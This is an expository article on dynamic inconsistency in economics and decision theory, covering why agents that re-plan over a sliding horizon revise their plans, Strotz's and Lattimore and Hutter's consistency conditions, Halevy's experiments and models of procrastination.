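# Dynamic inconsistency of moving-horizon objectives: why agents that re-plan over a sliding window change their minds

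## Plans, moving windows and changes of mind

Dynamic inconsistency, which economists also call time inconsistency, occurs when an agent's plan was best when the agent made it but is no longer best later, even though nothing unexpected has happened. It is mainly a subject in economics, where it applies to saving, borrowing and self-control, but the same structure appears wherever a person or machine repeatedly plans the same distance ahead. A household may always plan for the next ten years. A controller in a chemical plant may compute the best settings for the next fifty steps, apply the first and compute again. In both cases the goal changes slightly with each new plan because the period it covers has moved forward. The household's plan in 2030, for example, covers a year that its 2029 plan did not. Robert Strotz, an American economist, published the first formal analysis of dynamic inconsistency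 in the mid-1950s.

A sequential decision is a series of choices in which each choice affects what remains for the later ones. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, mentions a man who must ration fresh water to himself during an ocean voyage. If he drinks a cup today, he cannot drink it next week. The benefit he gets from a day's drinking is that day's utility. Engineers and computer scientists usually call this reward, and here the two words mean the same thing. To compare ways of rationing the water, he has to add up the utility of the days, and he may care about some days more than others. The discount function is the set of weights he puts on utility at different dates. If today has a weight of 1 and tomorrow has a weight of 1/2, a unit of utility tomorrow counts half as much as a unit today. A day with a weight of 0 does not affect his choice.

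A plan is the course of action an agent intends at one moment, and realised behaviour is what the agent goes on to do. Strotz illustrated the difference with a consumer who has a fixed stock. The consumer works out the best path of consumption for the whole period and starts to follow it. Later he reconsiders, works out the best path for what is left, and follows that one until he reconsiders again. His realised behaviour therefore consists of short segments of different plans, and as a whole it may match none of them. If he reconsiders continuously, he follows each plan only for the instant in which he makes it. An agent is called naive if it re-plans like this and assumes each time that it will keep to the new plan.

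### Calendar date and distance from now

Strotz distinguished two reasons for giving a future date a special weight. The weight he gives to drinking champagne next September 26 may depend on how far off that day is, or on the fact that it is his birthday. (SNAC's *Strotz, Robert H. (Robert Henry)*, a biographical record from the Northwestern University archives, gives his birth date as September 26, 1922.) A weight based on the birthday stays the same as the day approaches, while one based on distance changes, and probably rises.

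In symbols, an agent who plans at date τ looks for the consumption path that makes this sum as large as possible:

U(τ) = Σₜ λ(t − τ) · u(cₜ, t)

Here cₜ is consumption at date t, u is the utility it brings, and λ is the discount function, with λ(0) = 1. (Strotz wrote an integral over continuous time; the sum is the discrete-time version.) The calendar date enters through the t inside u, so the birthday's effect belongs there. Distance from now enters through t − τ. As time passes, τ grows and λ slides forward along the calendar, but nothing else in the formula changes. Earlier writers had mostly ignored the distinction between calendar date and distance from now. Strotz explained that they could do so because it has no consequences in a theory that treats the present date as fixed. Both kinds of weighting can produce the same plan today, and their effects differ only when the agent plans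 again.

A fixed deadline and a moving window are simple cases of the two kinds of objective. A fixed deadline counts everything up to one calendar date and nothing after it. A manager whose bonus depends on profits up to the end of 2035 considers ten years of profits at the start of 2026, nine a year later, and one at the start of 2035. A moving window counts only H periods, starting with the present one. A manager who always maximises the profits of the next ten years considers ten years in both 2026 and 2035, and every January a year that had counted for nothing begins to count in full. In the formula, the moving window is a λ equal to 1 for those H periods and 0 for all later ones.

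Strotz covered this case in a footnote, following a suggestion that the economist Paul Rosenstein-Rodan made in 1934. If the horizon lies at H when the agent first plans, it lies at H + τ when the agent plans at date τ. Strotz cautioned that the horizon moves only in the objective, and that the stock the consumer has to live on does not grow with it.

### The three-day cake

An eater has a cake of size 1 and three days to eat it. Each day, the eater gives equal weight to that day and the next, and none to any later day. A portion of size c has utility ln c, so its marginal utility is 1/c, and an extra crumb is worth more on a day when the portion is small.

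On day 1 the eater maximises ln c₁ + ln c₂. Day 3 lies outside the window, so she plans to leave nothing for it, and c₂ = 1 − c₁. The sum is largest when marginal utility is equal on both days, so 1/c₁ = 1/(1 − c₁) and c₁ = 1/2. Her plan is (1/2, 1/2, 0), and she eats the first half.

On day 2 half the cake is left, and she had planned to finish it today. But the window now covers days 2 and 3, so she maximises ln c₂ + ln c₃ with c₂ + c₃ = 1/2. The solution is again to halve what is left, so she eats 1/4 and keeps 1/4. On day 3 the window extends to day 4, when there will be no cake to eat, so she finishes what is left. The realised path is (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), which differs from her day 1 plan.

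Shefrin (2025), in *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, gives the general rule for logarithmic utility and any discount function. On each date the agent consumes a share of the remaining stock equal to the present date's weight divided by the total weight of the present and all later dates. For the cake, the shares are 1/(1+1+0) = 1/2 on day 1, 1/(1+1) = 1/2 on day 2 and 1/1 = 1 on day 3, so day 3 receives 1 × (1 − 1/2) × (1 − 1/2) = 1/4 of the cake, as before.

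The eater ignored day 3 at the start, but short sight alone does not produce the result, as two other eaters show. Both have the same cake and the same logarithmic utility, but each has a fixed deadline, one at the end of day 2 and the other at the end of day 3.

| Objective | Plan on day 1 | Plan on day 2 for the rest | Realised path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving window of two days | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |
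| Fixed deadline, end of day 2 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| Fixed deadline, end of day 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

The eater with the two-day deadline is as short-sighted on day 1 as the eater with the window and makes the same plan, so an observer who saw only that day could not tell them apart. The eater with the deadline keeps to her plan on day 2 because she still gives day 3 no weight.

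The eater with the window changes plans because the relative weight of day 2 and day 3 changes. On day 1 the eater weighs them as 1 to 0, and on day 2 as 1 to 1. Strotz described the consistent case with calendar years. If the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is the same in 1957 as it was in 1956, then a division between the two years that was right in 1956 is still right in 1957. Only a discount function of a very special form preserves all such comparisons, and a moving window does not have that form.

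Whether the change of mind did any harm depends on which day's objective we use to judge it. Under day 1's objective, the plan has a utility of 2 ln(1/2), about −1.39, and the realised path has a utility of ln(1/2) + ln(1/4), about −2.08, so the change is a loss. Under day 2's objective, which includes day 3, keeping to the plan would have had a utility of minus infinity, because the plan leaves nothing for day 3. Someone who cared equally about all three days would also prefer the realised path to the plan, though she would like three equal portions better still. The inconsistency is the gap between plan and behaviour, which exists whichever objective is right.

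### What sets it apart from other changes of mind

The eater could have foreseen on day 1 everything that happened to her. She knew the size of the cake and that a third day would come, and she could have worked out that she would want cake on it. Dynamic inconsistency in the strict sense requires that the later plan differ from the earlier one even though the agent's expectations about its circumstances and its own future desires have come true. Strotz left risk and uncertainty out of his model for the same reason, thinking that they would only clutter the analysis.

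A traveller who packs for sun and repacks after hearing a forecast of rain has changed her plan because of new information. If she had known the forecast at the start, she would have packed for rain then. A person who unexpectedly stops liking cake has changed tastes, whereas the eater enjoys a given slice exactly as much on day 2 as on day 1.

Whether her preferences changed depends on how her objective is described. On day 1 she would have given nothing for a slice on day 3, and on day 2 she would give a good deal, so her objective changes every day if it is stated in calendar dates. It stays the same if it is stated relative to the present, because it always covers today and tomorrow. Shefrin borrows the term "frame of reference" from physics for this, and treats the change as real only if the relative standing of future events changes when the frame moves. Strotz says more bluntly that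 the man of today is "a different person with a new discount function", which is the old function shifted forward in time.

Economists also use the word inconsistency for a different problem, one that governments face. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government may be unable to stand by its best plan even when its objective is fixed and everyone agrees on it. Their simplest example is a flood plain. The best outcome is that nobody builds there, so a government might announce that it will never pay for dams and levees. But once houses are built, protecting them is the better course, and people who foresee this build anyway. The government's objective stays the same throughout, but its announcement can no longer influence the decision to build once people have made it. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward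 Prescott’s Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), which explains the award of that year's economics prize, the result arises because citizens act on their expectations of later policy. It doesn't depend on unforeseen shocks or on a conflict of aims between government and citizens. Kydland and Prescott wrote that myopia is not the cause, and they distinguished their case from earlier work on successive generations with different preferences. The cake eater's case is different because she would change her plan even if nobody else's expectations were involved.

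### Strotz's question

Strotz's paper appeared in the 1955–1956 volume of *The Review of Economic Studies*, so later writers date it to either year. He considered a person who chooses the consumption plan that seems best now but is free to reconsider it later. He concluded that this person will generally abandon the plan, even if his expectations about his future desires and means all come true. Strotz called people who fail to notice this about themselves spendthrifts. Those who do notice can either bind their future choices or pick the best plan among those they will really follow.

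He believed that nobody had analysed the problem before, but he named three people who had alluded to it: Paul Samuelson in 1937, Friedrich Hayek in *The Pure Theory of Capital* (1941), and Maurice Allais. Samuelson's remark is the most instructive. His model had a person discount future utility at a constant rate. Near the end of the paper, he observed that this person would make the same decisions if they discounted from each new present moment instead of from the beginning of the period. Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, quotes the passage, which Samuelson introduced as "a less important point". She argues that Samuelson's real aim was to find a way of measuring utility, and that the theory of choice over time was a by-product. If so, that would explain why he noted that his own discount function did not change the person's decisions but did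 not consider other functions.

The idea that people discount the future simply because it is remote was much older. Strotz cited William Stanley Jevons, Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk and Alfred Marshall for it. He assumed, without being certain, that Arthur Pigou meant the same thing when he described people as seeing future pleasures through a defective telescope. Böhm-Bawerk had come close to describing the change of mind itself. Shefrin, following the economist George Loewenstein, points to his passage on a person who gives in to a present temptation while knowing that he will regret it tomorrow. These writers described how the future looks to a person on one date, whereas Strotz asked what happens when the same person looks again on the next.

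Few people took up the question at first. Almost twenty years later, the psychologist George Ainslie reviewed explanations of why distant rewards motivate people so little in *Specious Reward* (1975). He still described Strotz as the only modern author to have analysed the problem in any detail.

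## Which objectives let a plan stand

Strotz concluded that a person who keeps reconsidering will keep confirming the original plan only if the discount weight λ changes by the same proportion for each further unit of delay. This is exponential discounting in continuous time and geometric discounting in discrete time.

### Strotz's condition

In Strotz's original continuous form, the objective of a consumer with a stock K to use up by date T is to maximise:

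Φ(τ) = ∫₀ᵀ λ(t − τ) · u[C(t), t] dt, subject to ∫₀ᵀ C(t) dt = K

C(t) is his rate of consumption at date t. Suppose that he plans at date 0, and write u_C(t) for the marginal utility of consumption at date t. If he moves a little consumption from date s to date t, he gains λ(t) · u_C(t) per unit and gives up λ(s) · u_C(s). Whenever these two amounts differ, some shift improves the plan. In the best plan they are therefore equal for every pair of dates:

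λ(t) · u_C(t) = constant

Strotz derived this from the calculus of variations and called it "quite obvious". The size of the constant depends on the stock, and the solution is a maximum as long as marginal utility falls with consumption. Since the product is constant, marginal utility must rise along the plan at the same proportional rate at which the weight falls:

λ′(t)/λ(t) = −u_C′(t)/u_C(t)

Now let him stop at a later date τ and plan again. What he has consumed is history, the remaining stock is K(τ), and the weight on date t has become λ(t − τ). The same reasoning gives, for every t from τ onwards:

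λ′(t − τ)/λ(t − τ) = −u_C′(t)/u_C(t)

For the consumer to keep the old plan, the same consumption path must satisfy both equations. The right-hand sides are then identical, so the left-hand sides must be too, which means the weight changes at the same proportional rate at delay t as at delay t − τ. This must hold for every τ, including τ = t, so the rate at any delay equals the rate at zero delay. The only functions with a constant proportional rate of change are λ(t) = kᵗ. Conversely, if λ has this form, the two equations coincide and the stock left at τ is exactly what the rest of the old plan requires, so the consumer confirms the plan. Strotz called this the harmony case.

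The cake eater meets this condition if she halves the weight for each day of delay. On day 1 the three days then have weights 1, 1/2 and 1/4, and with logarithmic utility her portions are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, in proportion to the weights. On day 2 she has 3/7 of the cake left and weights of 1 and 1/2, which again gives 2/7 and 1/7, so she keeps to her plan even though she discounts heavily and leaves little for day 3.

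The constant rate in this result is the person's own discount rate, which is independent of the market rate of interest. Anyone who can lend or borrow at the market rate will arrange spending so that their trade-off between two dates matches that rate, whatever the shape of λ. Strotz also admitted that the derivation does not explain why a person's weights should be exponential.

He then showed that the result holds beyond the simple consumption problem. Utility may depend on many quantities, including past and future ones, and the constraints may be arbitrarily complicated, provided that neither changes with the planning date. For plans to agree in all such problems, the later objective must be a positive multiple of the earlier one. The weights λ = kᵗ satisfy this condition because planning Δ later multiplies every weight by k to the power −Δ.

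Later writers often shortened Strotz's result to the claim that only exponential discounting is consistent. Drouhin (2017), in *Non-Stationary Additive Utility and Time Consistency*, argues that this is misleading, because Strotz let utility itself depend on the calendar date. Take λ(t − τ) = e^(−θ(t−τ)), and let the utility function be e^(θt) · w[C(t), t]. The two exponentials multiply to e^(θτ), which is the same for all dates t and so doesn't affect the choice. The consumer in effect maximises the plain sum of w, and w may favour some calendar dates over others in any pattern. Drouhin therefore calls the exponential form a mathematical artefact. With the fixed deadline, for example, λ equals 1 throughout, which is exponential with k = 1, and utility drops to zero after the deadline.

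### A test for any set of weights

It is simpler to put all the weights in one function than to divide them between λ and u. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) did this for an agent that acts in steps and receives a reward at each step. Let d(k, t) be the weight that the agent at step k gives to a reward at step t. In Strotz's model, the weight depends only on the delay t − k. Lattimore and Hutter let it depend on k and t in any way, so an agent may, for example, become more far-sighted with age.

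They call such weights time-consistent if, in every possible environment and after every possible history, the best action is the same whether the agent judges it by the present step's weights or by those of any earlier step. Their theorem is that this holds exactly when, for each k, there is a positive number α(k) such that

d(k, t) = α(k) · d(1, t) for all t ≥ k

The weights at step k are the first step's weights on the remaining dates, possibly all multiplied by a common factor α(k). This is sufficient because the factor multiplies the value of every course of action by the same number, so their order doesn't change.

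An environment with one choice shows that the condition is necessary. At step k the agent can secure either a reward a, which arrives at step s, or a reward b, which arrives at a later step t. Suppose a · d(1, s) = b · d(1, t), so that the two rewards are equally good by the first step's weights. If the weight of t relative to s has risen by step k, the agent at step k strictly prefers b. A slight increase in a then makes the agent at step 1 strictly prefer a and plan to take it, but if the increase is small enough, the agent at step k still takes b. If the relative weight of t has fallen instead, a slight increase in b produces the opposite reversal. A consistent agent must therefore keep the ratio d(k, t)/d(k, s) at its original value for every pair of steps s and t, which is possible only if a single number α(k) scales all the original weights.

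For a plan to stand, a step that has zero weight at the start must keep zero weight later. Suppose instead that step t has zero weight at step 1 but positive weight at step k, while step s has positive weight at both. The agent at step 1 then plans to take reward a at step s over reward b at step t, however small a is, but the agent at step k gives up a if b is large enough.

Strotz's result follows in two lines. If the weights depend only on delay, the weight that step 2 puts on date t + 1 equals the weight that step 1 put on date t, so d(2, t+1) = d(1, t). Consistency requires d(2, t+1) = α(2) · d(1, t+1). Together they give d(1, t+1) = d(1, t)/α(2) for every t, so each weight is the previous one times the fixed factor γ = 1/α(2), and the weights are geometric. (The factor has to be the same for everything the agent values: an objective that adds two rewards discounted at different geometric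 rates fails the test.)

By the theorem, any weights chosen for the calendar at step 1 and kept from then on are consistent, and every consistent set of weights arises in this way, up to scaling. The scaling has a natural interpretation when discounting stands for the risk of death. Lattimore and Hutter note that geometric weights suit an agent that dies with the same probability, 1 − γ, at every step, but the risk can also vary. If S(t) is the chance of living from birth to step t, an agent alive at step k has a chance S(t)/S(k) of living to see step t. An agent that uses these chances as weights discounts at a rate that changes with age, but it still keeps its plans, because living to step k has raised the chance of reaching each later date by the same factor.

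Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, had already used the recipe to build an agent whose foresight grows. He gave a reward at step t the weight 1/(t(t+1)), with t counted from the start of the agent's life. To compare these weights with a window, he defined the effective horizon at step k as the number of steps after which at most half of the remaining weight is left. For these weights it is exactly k. At step 10, half of the remaining weight lies on steps 10 to 19, and at step 100, half lies on steps 100 to 199. Under geometric discounting the effective horizon is constant, at about 14 steps for γ = 0.95. Hutter found the growing horizon appealing because people of age k seldom plan more than about k years ahead. The agent's plans stand even though its horizon lengthens, because the relative weight of any two steps, such as 20 and 30, stays the same throughout its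 life.

In continuous time the condition has the same form. Drouhin credits H. Stuart Burness with proving in 1976 that discount weights are consistent if they are a product of two factors, one depending on the decision date and the other on the reward date. He complains that the result has had very little attention. Drouhin's own example is the weight t/s, for a decision at age t about consumption at age s. In terms of the delay D = s − t, this weight is 1/(1 + D/t).

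Hyperbolic discounting, which many economists and psychologists use to describe human impatience, has weights of 1/(1 + κD), where a smaller κ means more patience. Drouhin's weight has this form, with κ equal to 1/t. A hyperbolic discounter whose κ stays fixed will revise plans, but one whose κ shrinks in inverse proportion to age will not, even though the two may have identical weights on any single day.

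The table applies the test to six objectives. Its numerical columns give the weight of step 3 divided by the weight of step 2, first when the agent plans at step 1 and then when it re-plans at step 2. The values are for γ = 0.9, H = 2, κ = 1 and a deadline at step 3 or later.

| Objective | Weight d(k, t) for t ≥ k | Ratio seen from step 1 | Ratio seen from step 2 | Does the plan stand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
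| Geometric | γ^(t−k) | 0.9 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Fixed deadline at step m | 1 up to step m, then 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Age-based power weights | 1/(t(t+1)) | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Flat moving window | 1 if t − k < H, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Geometric, cut off at H | γ^(t−k) if t − k < H, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.9 | No |
| Hyperbolic, fixed κ | 1/(1 + κ(t−k)) | 0.67 | 0.5 | No |

Age-based power weights fall as a power of the calendar step. Hutter's 1/(t(t+1)), for example, behaves like 1/t² when t is large. For the fixed deadline, the test applies only up to step m, because later rewards have no weight.

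A "No" in the last column means that the objective leads to a reversal in at least one environment, since the definition requires agreement in every environment. The same objective may produce plans that never change in many others. For instance, the cake eater never changes its plan with a three-day window, because all three days are in view from the start.

### Two causes of revision

The three failures in the table have two different causes. Under hyperbolic discounting, the agent considers every date from the beginning but changes their relative weights as time passes. Under a flat moving window, dates already in view keep equal weights while they remain ahead, and the agent changes its plan because a new date has entered. Geometric weights with a cut-off fail for the same reason as the flat window, because the ratio between the weights of neighbouring dates inside the window is always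 γ and relative weights change only when a new date enters.

In the table, moving one step nearer lowers the later date's weight under hyperbolic discounting (from 0.67 to 0.5) and raises it under the window (from 0 to 1). The revisions to the plan also go in opposite directions. If the cake eater has hyperbolic weights with κ = 1, the days count 1, 1/2 and 1/3 on day 1, and she plans portions of 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. On day 2 she has 5/11 left and weights of 1 and 1/2, so she eats 10/33 instead of the planned 9/33, leaving less for day 3 than she intended. The eater with the two-day window left more for day 3 than she had planned.

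The timing also differs, because a hyperbolic discounter changes its mind when a reward is close, while an agent with a flat sliding window does so as soon as a new date enters the window, however distant that date is. Lattimore and Hutter describe a choice between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days. Many people say they would wait for the $110, but take the $100 when the thirtieth day comes. A hyperbolic discounter with κ = 0.2 per day behaves this way if utility is proportional to money. It prefers the $110 from 30 days away. The two options are equally good when the $100 is 5 days away, since 100/(1 + 0.2 × 5) and 110/(1 + 0.2 × 6) both equal 50, and after that the discounter prefers the $100. An agent with a flat window of 31 days, counting today, plans to take the $100 because the thirtieth day is just inside the window and the thirty-first just outside. Tomorrow both days are inside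 and count equally, so the agent switches to the $110 and does not switch back.

How much a new date matters depends on its weight in the objective. It has full weight in a flat window, but a weight of about 0.006 in a 50-step window with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. Losses from inconsistency shrink with this weight when the window is long enough.

At the other extreme, a window of a single step produces no strict reversals. At step 1 the agent counts only the reward at step 1, so it is indifferent between all plans for later steps, and nothing it does later can be worse by its earlier objective. (It still fails the formal test, because its indifference at step 1 turns into a preference at step 2.) A strict reversal requires the agent to prefer one plan for a future step and then abandon it for a reward that was previously outside the window. The window must therefore include at least one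 future step, so strict reversals begin at H = 2. Suppose the agent can have a reward of 1 at step 2 or a reward of 2 at step 3, and need not choose until step 2. At step 1 it counts only the smaller reward and plans to take it. At step 2 it counts both and waits. With a longer window, the same reversal happens between the last step in the window and the one after it.

An agent can both discount hyperbolically and plan over a short window. Findley and Caliendo (2014), in *Interacting mechanisms of time inconsistency*, combined the two in one model of saving. They found that hyperbolic discounting has no effect on consumption and saving when the planning horizon is short and fixed. They describe this as a paradox. Economists have used hyperbolic discounting to represent impulsiveness and short planning horizons to represent myopia, and one might expect a person with both to save even less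 than a person with only one. The result is at least a reason not to treat the window as a crude version of hyperbolic discounting.

### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

In most experiments on impatience, researchers question people on only one day. They ask whether someone prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, and then whether the preference holds when both payments are delayed by 30 days. If it does not, they usually conclude that the person will go back on plans. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separated three properties that this inference conflates. He defined them for dated payments, each a sum of money and the date it arrives.

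Stationarity holds if, on a single day, a person's ranking of two dated payments stays the same when both move by an equal amount of time. Time invariance holds if the ranking stays the same from day to day when each payment's date is measured from the day of the question. For example, a person who today prefers $110 in two weeks to $100 in one week will do so on any other day. Time consistency holds if the ranking stays the same from day to day when the payments keep their calendar dates. For example, the person ranks $100 on 1 June and $110 on 8 June the same way whenever they consider them.

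Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third, but none of them implies another on its own. For example, suppose someone with time-invariant and time-consistent preferences is indifferent today between $100 in week 1 and $105 in week 2. By time invariance, four weeks from now she will be indifferent between $100 in week 5 and $105 in week 6. By time consistency, she must also be indifferent between those two payments today. Delaying both of the original payments by four weeks therefore leaves her indifferent, as stationarity requires. The other two cases work in the same way. Drouhin adds the corollary that if one property holds and another fails, the third must fail too.

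The moving window is time-invariant because it always covers the same length of time from the present. If it is longer than one step, it is not time-consistent, so by the corollary it is not stationary. This can also be checked directly, since if two payments lie just inside the window and both are delayed by a day, the later one drops out. Hyperbolic weights with a fixed κ are also time-invariant but neither time-consistent nor stationary.

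The fixed deadline is time-consistent but neither time-invariant nor stationary. The manager whose bonus runs to the end of 2035 cares in 2026 about profits nine years ahead, but in 2027 she does not, which breaks time invariance. In 2026 she may prefer a large profit in 2035 to a small one in 2034, but delaying both by two years, past the deadline, leaves her indifferent, which breaks stationarity. Age-based power weights fall into the same class. Group preferences can too, and *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016) presents a model of collective choice in which they do.

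An agent is also inconsistent if it discounts geometrically on every day but with a γ that changes from one day to the next. Its preferences on each day are stationary, so no test on a single day would reveal the problem. But its plans change with γ, and Hutter remarks that one cannot adapt γ over time and remain consistent. An agent needs age-based weights to grow more patient without breaking its plans.

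Preferences can violate stationarity without being flawed. Someone who wants champagne on her birthday but not a week later has non-stationary preferences, yet she doesn't change her mind as the date approaches. The essay *Time consistency and stationarity* makes the point with a similar case about wine. It concludes that time consistency has some intuitive appeal but stationarity has none, and that the argument from one to the other depends on assuming time invariance. That assumption is often reasonable for a machine with a fixed program, but whether it holds for people is an empirical question.

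Halevy tested first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia for stationarity, time invariance and time consistency. Each student completed a list of choices between $100 and a sum from $99 to $110 a week later, in steps of $1. Halevy recorded the switching point, the sum at which the student became willing to wait. The students completed one list with the $100 paid immediately and another with it paid in four weeks. Four weeks later they completed the second list again, with the $100 now paid immediately. Equal switching points in the first two lists indicate stationarity, equal switching points in the two lists with immediate payment indicate time invariance, and equal switching points in the two lists about the same calendar dates indicate time consistency. The table lists his results for 117 students alongside objectives that have the same properties. These objectives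 are only illustrations, because the experiment did not identify any student's weights.

| Properties | An objective with these properties | Students |
|---|---|---|
| All three | Geometric, fixed γ | 41 |
| Time-invariant only | Moving window; hyperbolic with fixed κ | 12 |
| Stationary only | Geometric, γ changing over time | 25 |
| Time-consistent only | Fixed deadline; age-based power weights | 15 |
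| None | Moving window that grows longer over time | 24 |

Just under half of the students, 56 of 117, were time-consistent. Only 12 of the other 61 fit the standard account, in which preferences are the same every day and their shape causes the inconsistency. A test on the first day alone would have passed 25 students who later changed their minds and flagged 15 who did not. Halevy found similar proportions in a second experiment with 59 students and a different payment method. Treating switching points $1 apart as equal raises the time-consistent share to 60% in the main experiment and 56% in the second.

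These figures are rough, since they rest on three switching points per student and on small sums over short delays. Some of the variation probably has little to do with discounting. Of the 25 students who took every immediate payment of $100 in at least one list, only 4 were time-invariant, and Halevy suggests that many of them were short of cash on one of the two days. He attributes the choices of some students who satisfied only time consistency to how far they trusted the experimenter. A student may at first doubt that any later payment will come, but be willing to wait another week if the payment is still on offer after four weeks. The risk of default then affects the student's choices in the same way as the risk of death in the survival-weights case.

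*Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) extends the link between stationarity and geometric weights to preferences over dated rewards that are only nearly stationary. It shows that if the violation of stationarity is small, the actual discount factor d(t) is close to a geometric one, γᵗ, with distance measured by the logarithm of d(t)/γᵗ. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) applies Halevy's reasoning to a reward that arrives at a random time. In that setting, the standard rule of averaging discounted utility over the possible dates satisfies stationarity, but so do other ways of valuing the reward.

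## What an agent does when it re-plans without foreseeing its changes of mind

A naive agent carries out only the first move of each plan before it makes the next one, as the cake eater did with her three portions. Strotz drew this as a graph of consumption over time, with one curve for each plan. He thickened each curve from the date of its plan to the date of the next one, so the thick arcs together show the consumer's actual consumption. This consumption adds up to the original stock, because each new plan starts from what is left.

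If the agent re-plans continuously, the arcs shrink to points. Tyson (2007), in *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner*, shows how to compute the resulting path in two stages. The first stage finds the best plan from date t onwards, given the stock at t, and the rate at which that plan uses the stock at t. This is the rate at which the stock actually falls, for any date and any stock, so it defines a differential equation. The second stage solves that equation from the initial stock.

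Suppose that a cake keeps for a hundred days and that an eater with logarithmic utility always looks ten days ahead. At every moment she plans to finish the cake in ten days at an even pace, so she eats at a rate of one tenth of the remaining cake per day. After t days, e^(−t/10) of the original cake is left. On day 10, when she first planned to finish it, she still has 37%.

Tyson quotes a 1973 complaint by Blackorby and three co-authors that such behaviour, looked at afterwards, "makes no sense from any point of view". This is slightly overstated, because a person who gave the three days weights of 2, 1 and 1 would choose the cake eater's realised path. But none of the eater's own successive objectives would have picked that path as a whole. Strotz saw nothing irrational in any single revision, and thought it would be irrational to stick to an old plan merely because it used to be the best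 one.

### The growing prize

The cake eater loses little by most standards when she changes her mind, but the agent in an example from Lattimore and Hutter ends up with nothing. A prize is worth t/(t+1) if the agent takes it at step t, so its value rises from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on towards 1. The agent can take the prize only once, and it receives nothing until then.

Suppose an agent with a flat window of two steps can take a prize worth 1/2 at step 1 or 2/3 at step 2. It waits, intending to take the prize at step 2. At step 2 it can take 2/3 now or 3/4 at step 3, so it waits again. At every step t, the prize is worth t/(t+1) now and (t+1)/(t+2) at the next step, which is more, so the agent never takes it and its total reward is zero.

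An agent that discounts geometrically with a factor of 0.9 compares 0.9^(t−1) · t/(t+1) across all steps t. The value is largest at step 3, and the agent takes the prize there because re-planning does not change its plan.

| Step | Prize now | Prize at the next step | Present value at step 1, factor 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.800 | 0.608 |
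| 4 | 0.800 | 0.833 | 0.583 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.857 | 0.547 |

A longer window does not help the agent. With a window of 50 steps, it plans at step 1 to take the prize at step 50, then at step 2 to take it at step 51, and it also ends with nothing. A one-step window is better than either, because the agent sees only the current prize and takes 1/2 immediately.

Nor is the waiting itself a mistake. An agent with a fixed deadline at step 50 also waits until step 50, and then it collects 50/51. Its date stays where it was, while the date in the window agent's plan recedes by one step at every step. (With neither a deadline nor discounting there is no best plan at all, because the prize approaches 1 without ever reaching it.)

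Endless delay depends on how the rewards are set up. A better prize is always in view, the agent cannot have both the present prize and the later one, and waiting carries no penalty, so even a tiny improvement is reason enough to wait. At step 1,000, the agent passes up a prize of 0.999 for one that is larger by about one millionth.

Removing any of these features ends the delay. If the prize grew until step 10 and then shrank, the agent would take it at step 10. If the agent could take a new prize at every step, it would, because taking one would no longer rule out the next. With a penalty of 0.01 for each step of waiting, it would take the prize at step 9, where the gain from waiting one more step, 1/((t+1)(t+2)), is 1/110, which is less than the penalty.

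Discounting inside the window works like a charge. An agent that sees only two steps ahead and multiplies the later prize by 0.9 waits at steps 1 and 2 and takes the prize at step 3, just as the geometric agent with unlimited foresight does. Its weights fail the consistency test, but it loses nothing here. A naive hyperbolic discounter also collects a prize. Any later prize is worth less than 1 and counts for at most 1/(1+κ) after discounting, so the agent stops by step 1/κ.

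Lattimore and Hutter call the window agent's behaviour the worst possible result of inconsistent discounting. They also note that game-playing programs which search a fixed number of moves ahead are common and seldom behave like this. They conjecture that this is because few strategic games have such rewards, but they offer no measurements.

### Partial naivety

The agent with the sliding window wrongly believes at every step that it will take the prize at the next one. If it foresaw that it would wait again, it would take the prize now. An agent between these extremes expects to change its mind but underestimates by how much. *Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000) gave the first formal definition of such an agent, for people with a bias towards the present.

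A person in their model values utility from today onwards as

uₜ + β · (δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + …)

δ is an ordinary geometric discount factor, and β, a number below 1, is an extra discount on everything after today. β̂ is the person's belief about the β that her later selves will have. She is sophisticated if β̂ = β, so that she predicts herself correctly, and naive if β̂ = 1, so that she expects to have no present bias from tomorrow on. If β̂ is strictly between β and 1, she is partially naive.

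To illustrate the effect of this belief, suppose a task lowers her utility by 10 on the day she does it and raises it by 1 on every later day, with β = 0.9 and δ = 0.99. The benefits, discounted by δ, add up to 99. Doing the task today is worth −10 + 0.9 × 99 = 79.1. Doing it tomorrow is worth 0.9 × 0.99 × (99 − 10) = 79.3, and doing it the day after is worth 78.5, so she would like to put it off by one day but not by two.

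Whether she ever does the task depends on what she expects of tomorrow's self. A self with present bias b prefers doing the task at once to doing it a day later if b is at least c/(δ(c + v)), where c is the cost and v the daily benefit. This threshold is 0.918 in the example. If β̂, the value of b she expects her later selves to have, is above the threshold, she is sure that tomorrow's self will do the task, so she leaves it. She reasons the same way every day and never does it. If β̂ is below the threshold, she expects later selves to be as tempted as she is, and she finishes the task by the second day. A person who is slightly too optimistic about herself thus gives up a net benefit of 89 for a preference worth 0.2.

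O'Donoghue and Rabin prove more generally that severe procrastination in any given situation requires some minimum degree of naivety, but that a person with even slight naivety will procrastinate severely in some situation. In the example, adjusting the daily benefit until the threshold falls between her β and her β̂ would create such a situation.

The result depends on the strong assumption that the person is certain of her β̂ and does not revise it, even though her own behavior contradicts it every day. O'Donoghue and Rabin acknowledge that this assumption is central to their analysis. They suggest that someone may learn that she has a problem in general and still underestimate it in each particular case.

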